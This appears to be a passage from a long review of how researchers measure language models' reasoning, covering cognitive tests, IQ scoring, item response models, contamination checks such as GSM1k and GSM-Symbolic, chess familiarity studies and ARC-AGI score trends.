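- **Spatial working memory**, in which it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that it should know are empty.
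- **Wisconsin Card Sorting**, in which it matches cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each match was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

The tests covered ten models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On the matrix puzzles, the format reversed the ranking of people and models. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles and 43% of the multiple-choice text puzzles. GPT-5 solved 28% of the picture puzzles, averaged over seven layouts, and 54% of the text puzzles. The best model on pictures, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, solved 49%.

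GPT-5 scores poorly on the picture puzzles and better than people on the text puzzles, but neither result alone is a safe basis for judging its fluid ability. The text puzzles are not translations of the picture puzzles. They use rules such as "each string has an even number of vowels", which people find tedious to check by eye. The human score on the text puzzles also comes from only nine people, who did 15 puzzles each.

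The box-searching test gives a cleaner comparison because the task stays the same when the format changes. In the hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only an image of the grid, 0.99 with both image and text, and 1.00 with text alone. The benchmark's creators conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. Misreading the image is a simpler explanation for GPT-5. In the image-only version, it chose a nonexistent box in about 13 of its 99 guesses per run, and o4-mini, a weaker OpenAI model, did so in 98 of 144.

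The models did best on card sorting, where several scored in the human range. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same test as their example of adapting to unstated rules, an ability on which they gave GPT-5 a score of zero. The two studies adapted the test differently, and in this case the adaptation apparently affected the scores as much as the choice of model did.

Long reasoning did not always help on the supposed test of fluid ability. Four models did better on the multiple-choice text puzzles when it was switched off. The creators think long chains of thought made the wrong options more distracting. Some models also reasoned until they reached their output limit, which lowers their scores without revealing anything about their ability.

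The NeuroCognition paper also contains the factor analysis of 156 models mentioned earlier, in which one factor explained 75% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only that factor, and the loadings of the 10 established benchmarks on it ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. The paper argues that standard benchmarks are therefore largely redundant and that its own tests add something new. But the factor analysis did not include those tests, which only ten models had taken.

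Among those ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated 0.86 with average performance on standard benchmarks. Scores on the picture matrices correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average, so they measure something different, though it may be vision more than reasoning. The matrix scores also correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar grid puzzles. That correlation is based on six models, one of which scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as any of the others.

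### Do IQ tests fail on models, or does the scoring fail?

An IQ score compares a person with other people:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (*X* − μ)/σ

*X* is the person's raw score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of raw scores in the human population. An IQ of 115 is therefore one standard deviation above average. IQ is useful because people who do well on the test's items also tend to do well on many other items. A language model with the same raw score may not do well on those other items, so its IQ could predict much less.

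Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and calls the use of CHC tests on models a category error. The evidence comes from eight models' answers to questions on four CHC abilities. Reddy scored each answer in two ways. Exact matching gave a point only if the answer was identical to the expected one, while an AI judge looked for the right idea and ignored length and style. The averages were:

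| Ability | Exact match | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 42% | 59% |
| Crystallized knowledge | 100% | 37% |
| Quantitative ability | 26% | 71% |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 50% |

In three of the rows, the judge gives higher scores than exact matching. This is expected, because models tend to answer in full sentences, and "The capital of France is Paris" does not exactly match "Paris". This is a problem with giving human tests to models, but a better scoring rule fixes it.

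In the crystallized row, the judge's score is lower than the exact-match score. That can't be right, because an answer identical to the expected one contains the right idea. The likely cause is a fault in the scoring program, the answer key or the judge. Reddy instead treats the contradiction as proof that human tests do not suit models, but no fact about how models think could make "Paris" both identical to the expected answer and wrong. Reddy's own example, a question about Paris, also suggests a scoring fault, since it gets 0 for exact match and 1 from the judge, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

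There are other signs of a fault. The abstract describes exact-match accuracy on crystallized tasks as both close to zero and 100%. The judge's printed instructions assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers, although this may be a misprint. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the highest IQ, 121, and GPT-5 received 100, yet the judge scored GPT-5 higher on all four abilities. A second method of calculating IQ gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.

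Reddy also calculates that the probability of eight models all scoring 100% by chance is about 10⁻¹²⁰. The calculation treats every answer as a coin toss, but a model isn't guessing when it knows a fact such as the capital of France.

Psychologists derived the CHC model from differences among people, who have limited short-term memory and forget what they learn. Language models have different limits, so a test that separates two abilities in people may not separate them in models. Reddy's data neither support nor refute this broader argument, so it needs a better test.

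### Estimating knowledge and reasoning from separate questions

An item response model estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of every question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version with two numbers per question is:

*P*(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty and *a* is 2, the chance is 88%. Unlike a percentage score, the ability estimate depends on which questions someone answered correctly.

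Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used such models to estimate knowledge and reasoning separately. They studied agents in eight scientific fields, where an agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools step by step. In one field, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for changes. For each field, experts wrote one set of questions about the facts the work requires and another about the inferences. The researchers fitted one item response model to the knowledge questions and another to the reasoning questions, then used both estimates to predict whether agents would succeed.

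The three language models differed most in reasoning. In the ion task, the strongest and weakest were more than 5.3 standard units apart, whereas the gap in knowledge about machine learning was 0.62. Higher reasoning ability predicted more success in every field and at every level of difficulty.

The published figures conflict, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributes beyond knowledge. The main text attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to reasoning ability. The abstract attributes the same 41.4% to the language model as a whole, and the appendix attributes 45.2% to knowledge and reasoning together. In all versions, the choice of software around the model accounts for under 2%.

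The sample is also too small to separate the two abilities with confidence. Knowledge and reasoning estimates were broadly correlated across the 24 combinations of model and field. The main exception was planning how to synthesize a molecule, where reasoning estimates were far higher than knowledge estimates. But each item response model has its own scale, so a reasoning score of 1 and a knowledge score of 1 do not represent equal amounts of ability. The exception may partly reflect how hard the two sets of questions were.

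### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate a question's difficulty from the question itself, whereas in an ordinary item response model it depends on who took the test. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person.

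One example is a logic puzzle: if every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E, what follows about A and E? The correct answer is that nothing follows. This puzzle might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A story about someone who looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that a friend has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

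OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings correlated 0.86 on average with the ratings they agreed on. The ratings raise doubts about what benchmarks measure. The ADeLe Team compared 14 benchmarks with their designers' claims, using a strict standard that requires questions at a range of levels. Nine of the 14 did not meet the standard for any of the abilities their designers claimed to measure.

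To score a language model on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for natural science knowledge, based on about 3,800 questions. Its average accuracy on those questions was 62%. Adding many more level 5 questions would lower that average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

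Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families, including OpenAI's o1. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while scores for logical and quantitative reasoning were higher in reasoning models. This is better evidence for a division between knowledge and reasoning than the factor analyses provided, because the two kinds of score vary with different properties of a model.

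The division is only approximate, though. Reasoning models also scored higher on understanding other minds, so the benefit went beyond logic and mathematics. The rule for selecting questions also allows ties. A chemistry question rated 4 for knowledge may also be rated 4 for logic, and a model that fails it could lack either the knowledge or the logic.

The ratings also predict success on individual questions. The researchers trained a predictor on the ratings for each language model, then measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over the 15 models, the predictors scored 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 on new tasks. Predictors that used the question text instead did about as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

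### Should researchers give up factor analysis?

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI, because the population of models keeps changing and the benchmarks cover too few abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble a wide enough range of tests. Burnell and colleagues found three factors while Ilić found one, and the team attributes this conflict to the changing population and the narrow benchmarks. An ADeLe profile depends only on the model being tested, so new releases don't change it.

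This is a good reason not to treat factors as a permanent description of what models can do. The team's further claim, that models can't be uneven if they have only one to three underlying abilities, is weaker. If every model were excellent at chemistry and poor at mazes, all of them would be uneven by human standards, but a single factor could still account for the differences among them.

Researchers who choose the abilities in advance can disagree about which to include. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed as not very informative about AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues give them a fifth of the total. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers then check which scales predict a model's results. But if many sets of categories predict about equally well, accurate prediction is not evidence that knowledge and reasoning are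 the right categories.

The scale for unusual questions is the least certain of the 18. Zhou and colleagues included it because a model may answer a familiar question correctly from memory, which would inflate its reasoning score. GPT-4o rates how likely a question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, but it can't check another model's training data.

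## How can a test rule out memorized answers?

Outsiders rarely know what a leading model's training data contained, so researchers try to write tests that the model could not have memorized. These tests differ in what they rule out.

GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, includes a problem about James, who writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. Over a year this comes to 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624 pages. Training data could help a model with this problem in several ways:

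| What the training data contained | How the model could answer |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the problem | Repeat "624" |
| A paraphrase, in which Maria writes to two cousins | Recognize the match and reuse the answer or the steps |
| Thousands of other problems that multiply several quantities | Apply a learned procedure |

Training text that copies or paraphrases benchmark questions is contamination. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, which removes exact copies but misses many paraphrases. Familiarity with a type of problem is a real ability, but it lets a model succeed without novel reasoning.

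### Writing the test again

The most direct remedy is a new test of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote to match GSM8K, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. Other people then solved every problem, and the researchers dropped those on which the answers disagreed. They also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

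A lower score on the new test is evidence of contamination only if the new test is no harder. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the GSM1k problems may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both. But these models solve so few problems of this kind that a difference in difficulty would hardly show in their scores.

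Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Scores dropped for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, but dropped little or not at all for the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower, solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not just repeating stored answers.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization in the models themselves. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they calculated this quantity for the GSM8K questions:

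(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token *x*ᵢ after reading the tokens before it, and *c* is the number of characters, included so that long and short texts can be compared. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops and a fairly low value. The Llemma models had high values and hardly dropped, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

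Leaked questions are therefore only part of the explanation. A developer can also inflate a score by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on it.

### How much of a drop is contamination?

Suppose that Model A scores 92% on a published test and 80% on a fresh version. Model B, trained before the original was published, scores 78% and 76%. Since Model B can't have memorized the original, its two-point fall estimates how much harder the fresh version is. The rest of Model A's fall is then the estimate for contamination:

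(92 − 80) − (78 − 76) = 10 points

This calculation makes four assumptions:

- Neither model has seen the fresh questions, and Model B has not seen the originals in some earlier source.
- The added difficulty costs both models the same number of points.
- Apart from contamination, nothing gives Model A an advantage on the original.
- The differences are not due to chance.

The second assumption makes little difference here. If the added difficulty instead changes both models' odds of a correct answer by the same factor, the estimate is 10.3 points. The assumption would matter much more if Model B had scored 5% on both versions, because a very weak model has few points to lose. GPT-2 has this problem as a control for GSM1k.

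The third assumption is doubtful in practice. If Model A's developer chose the version that did best on the original test, some of the ten points come from that choice and not from any leaked question.

Chance affects the ten-point difference less when there are more questions. With 1,000 questions in each version, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 to 15 points. With 100, it runs from about −5 to 25, so the data would be compatible with no contamination.

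### Changing the names and numbers

Writing new problems by hand is slow. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers. In a template for the letter problem, someone would write an *x*-page letter to *y* friends *z* times a week, and the answer would be 52*xyz*. The researchers made 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models.

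Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference. GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

They found much larger drops, of up to 65%, after adding an irrelevant statement to each problem. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. This mistake shows difficulty in judging which details matter, which a model could have without any contamination.

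The evidence from new numbers has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all of them freely downloadable. Fifty variants of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, so they used a statistical model that gives each original problem its own difficulty:

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*v* + β₂γ + *u*

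Here *v* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *u* is the adjustment for the problem that both come from. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, so it rises by about one for every extra digit. In the first analysis, which left out γ, β₁ was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Once they included γ, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The drop for phi-2 also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than learned patterns.

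A drop that isn't significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all took the same 100 problems, and smaller numbers in those problems would have helped every model. The retested models all date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 30 billion weights, so the dispute is about small, older models.

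Even a perfect score on the variants would not show how a model solved them. The new numbers prevent it from simply recalling a stored answer, but it could still reuse the steps of a stored solution, because they are the same in every variant.

### Questions newer than the model

A test can also use questions that nobody had published when the model was trained. LiveBench regularly adds new questions in maths, coding, data analysis and other fields. MathArena uses new mathematics contests, whose organizers already check that their problems are original.

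In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used contests to detect contamination as well as to avoid it. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, and used human contestants as an uncontaminated baseline. If the exam became harder, the human score at a given rank would fall, and an uncontaminated model's score should fall by a similar amount. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this baseline predicted, often by 10 to 20 points and in one case by about 40. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest that is less likely to be in training data.

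New questions can still resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, though most of the 8 were easy. New questions also guard against memorization only in models trained before the questions were published. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests from 2025, but it came out after all four, and MathArena marks such results as possibly contaminated.

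Results from 2026 are harder to attribute to leaks. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's US olympiad, which requires full proofs. The contest was in March and the paper appeared in May, so the problems had little time to enter training data. GPT-5 had scored only 38% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, also a proof contest. GPT-5.5 also scored 74% on research-level questions, which MathArena takes from new papers.

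Memorized answers can't explain results like these, but learned procedures could explain some of them. Balunovic and colleagues argue that new contest problems, unlike altered old ones, require new strategies. Some new problems must, but many techniques recur, which is why contestants practise on past papers.

### Changing the rules

Researchers can test whether a procedure is general by changing the conditions under which it has to work. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks. One was addition in unusual number bases. For example, 35 + 48 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, where 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

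A model could fail such a task because it ignored the new rule. The researchers therefore added a simpler check for each task, such as asking which number comes after 18 in base 9. (The answer is 20.)

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 all did worse under the changed rules, even in many cases where they passed the check. Accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. But on most tasks the models did better than chance, so some of what they had learned carried over. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the new ones.

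The best evidence that familiarity mattered is that the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. Difficulty alone would not obviously explain this. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases but did not close it.

Some of the changed tasks were probably inherently harder than the originals. For example, a musician naming a note of a melody in an unusual key might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect people would cope with the new rules given enough time, but they did not test any people.

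The results describe models from early 2023, before reasoning models. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) includes newer models but uses "counterfactual" in a different sense. Models must predict what a program would have produced if one thing about a past run had been different, which can require working out hidden facts about that run. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when they only had to predict the effect of a change, but scored less than half as well when they also had to work out the hidden facts. This gap isn't evidence of memorization, because the second task has an extra step.

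### Generated puzzles and invented rules

A program can generate unlimited new puzzles. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DRE-Bench, which has 36 tasks and over 3,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of numbers before and after a change. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, as in the ARC-AGI puzzles. For each task, one program produces grids of adjustable difficulty and another computes the answers.

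The tasks fall into four levels, and these are some of the average scores:

| Model | Attributes, such as size and count | Spatial, such as moving and rotating | Sequential, such as sorting and planning | Physical concepts, such as gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 59% | 58% | 44% | 8% |
| o1 | 62% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 63% | 36% | 1% |
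| Qwen2.5-32B | 35% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 65% | 29% | 14% | 0% |

The last two models are the same size and come from the same company, but only QwQ is a reasoning model, and it did much better on the first three levels. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generally outperform the others. But Claude 3.7, which they classed as a model without long reasoning, beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the two hardest levels.

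Because each task has many variants, the scores can show how narrowly a model has learned a rule. Claude 3.7 solved 82% of the puzzles that moved an object up and 95% for down, but only 48% for left and 44% for right. o1-mini did better on left and right than on up and down. Someone who understood the rule "move the object" would have no reason to find one direction much harder than another. The difference may come from writing the grid as text, which puts horizontal neighbours side by side and vertical neighbours far apart.

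The physical level is a poor test of novel reasoning because its rules rely on knowledge of gravity, reflection and expansion. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so their failures don't show what current models can do.

KOR-Bench states an unfamiliar rule in the question instead of making the model infer it. A question in this style might define *a* ◇ *b* as 2*a* + 3*b* and ask for 4 ◇ 5, which is 23. No stored fact about ◇ can help, but the model can still use a learned procedure for substituting numbers into formulas.

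Generated tests have a weakness that handwritten ones lack. Once the programs that generate the puzzles are public, a developer can use them to produce millions of puzzles for training. A model could then have practised every rule in the test without having seen the exact puzzles.

### Chess positions near to and far from known games

All of these tests compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, instead used three degrees of familiarity. Chess is suitable because databases record which positions have occurred in games, while the rules stay the same in every position. The researchers used 500 positions of each kind:

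- **Familiar** positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of over 2.7 million games between strong players.
- **Intermediate** positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database. They still looked somewhat like ordinary openings.
- **Unfamiliar** positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They too were absent from the database, and many could hardly arise in a real game.

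Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The chess program Stockfish then scored the move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

If Stockfish valued a position at +50 before the move and −150 after it, the loss was 200, or two pawns. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

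The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and later added Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These are the average losses, with the share of illegal moves in brackets:

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
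| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |

(The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and a target square, and the others are for standard chess notation, so small differences between the two groups mean little.)

Every model got worse as the positions became less familiar. In unfamiliar positions, the GPT models with little or no reasoning did no better than choosing legal moves at random, even when the researchers ignored the models' illegal moves. Newer GPT models that did not reason at length played much better than older ones in familiar positions, but only slightly better in unfamiliar ones.

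### What did extra reasoning add?

Moderate reasoning changed GPT-5's results more than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had. Its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in unfamiliar ones, but the drop in points was largest in the unfamiliar positions.

Pleiss and colleagues emphasize how many tokens this improvement required. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position, 11,800 on an intermediate one and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one. The improvement per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% for familiar positions, 7.2% for intermediate ones and 3.8% for unfamiliar ones. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

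The figures don't support that conclusion. Even perfect play in every unfamiliar position would have produced an improvement of only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, less than the result for intermediate positions, because an improvement can't exceed 100%. The measure mostly reflects how many tokens GPT-5 used. Reasoning also reduced illegal moves from 65% to 12% in random arrangements of pieces, where it should have done little if it only helped the model retrieve known moves.

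### Are unfamiliar positions harder in other ways?

The unfamiliar positions are also harder because the player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar and 3.4% of the intermediate positions. A player in check must end the threat to the king, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in about 22% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and only 0.9% of those without one. So it had mostly learned to follow the rules on unfamiliar boards, but it specifically struggled to notice or answer checks.

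Check doesn't fully explain the rise in GPT-4o's illegal moves, because even in positions without check, the rate rose from 33% in intermediate positions to 52% in unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues argue that someone who knows the rules should be slower on an unfamiliar board but no less accurate. They cite an experiment in which people looking for checks made errors less than 1% of the time, even with unfamiliar symbols for the pieces. That task was simpler than choosing a move, and no people took the chess test itself.

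The quality of legal moves is harder to interpret. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three kinds of position. If the higher figure is for the unfamiliar positions, as seems likely, its loss rose about 14-fold, close to the 16-fold rise for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Good moves may be harder to find in those positions. But random arrangements are also rare in Leela's practice games, so we can't use its results to separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

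The results for Claude and Gemini extend the pattern to early 2026, but only when the models do little or no long reasoning. Claude's result for unfamiliar positions also understates its ability. In 200 of the 500 positions, it began reasoning in ordinary text, against instructions, and reached the length limit. Excluding these answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72% to 54%, though the remaining positions may have been easier.

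Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare positions that could occur in a real game, matched to the familiar ones in pieces and number of legal moves. They also suggest giving people the same random positions. Both changes would help separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Running the newest models with long reasoning on such a set of positions would show how much of the gap remains.

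## Do the ARC-AGI puzzles measure novel reasoning?

Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so a model has to discover the rule as well as apply it. The chess study, by contrast, used unfamiliar positions but kept the rules of chess. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the leading models' scores on two versions of ARC-AGI rose from almost zero to almost perfect. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise comes from novel reasoning.

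### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or by supplying huge amounts of practice. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to what it already knew and how much experience it had. His full formula averages over many tasks, but its core is a ratio:

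intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people become equally skilled at a new card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000. If neither had played anything like it before, the faster learner has shown more intelligence.

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, like those in DRE-Bench, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, give an example in which a blue shape moves down one row and turns red. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers. With 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, one pair might look like this:

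```
1 1 0         0 0 0
0 0 0   -->   2 2 0
0 0 0         0 0 0
```

The puzzles are designed to hold constant the denominator of Chollet's ratio, which is prior knowledge and practice. They rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and they include only a few examples of each rule. This works fairly well for people but less well for language models, because outsiders don't know how many similar puzzles a model trained on. By Chollet's definition, a given score indicates less intelligence the more practice went into it.

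### From fixed puzzles to games

The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a brute-force program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, left out puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined several rules in one puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people's average solving time rose from about 30 seconds to about 300. Chollet co-founded the Foundation, which runs the tests.

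The change lowered AI systems' scores far more than people's. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second, while the 2020 winner fell from 17% to 1.6%. The paper treats scores below 5% as noise.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it has to experiment. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

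The Foundation also tried to make the games differ from one another. Its designers checked whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model uses *a*, the model's score for that level is:

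(*h*/*a*)²

A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 therefore gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Time spent reasoning doesn't count. The rules cap the score for a level at 115%, and later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that completed only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as people need, would score 6/15 × 25%, or 10%. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 60% of the games.

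All three versions have hidden test sets. In ARC-AGI-3, 25 games are public and 110 are hidden. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models, whose developers could in principle record the games. The other half are for a contest in which systems run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it could finish. The human baseline for each level leaves out anyone who failed to complete that level, so a full score means matching the typical successful player, who may be much better than the typical person.

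### How quickly the scores rose

On ARC-AGI-2, the best models took 18 months to go from noise to nearly full marks. ARC Prize reported the December 2025 score below, and the two scores from 2026 come from ARC Prize's results table:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

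ARC-AGI-3 took about six months. No model reached 1% at its release in March 2026. Since September, ARC Prize has reported results in two set-ups. The standard one is the same for every company, while the other uses an adapter that gives the model features of its developer's own service:

| Date | Model | Standard | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
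| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The July figure is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the later standard scores. (ARC Prize's table does not label the set-up for Fable's 97.7%, but it is evidently not the standard one.)

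### Failures of memory and perception

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% differ because of the software around the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries over to its next move only what it writes down. The adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had argued for such features in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

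Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that the missing points have more to do with memory than with reasoning. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, and it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. If weak reasoning had caused the low standard scores, a better record of the game should not have been enough to fix them. The adapted score is therefore the better guide to whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, though the standard score is useful for comparing companies.

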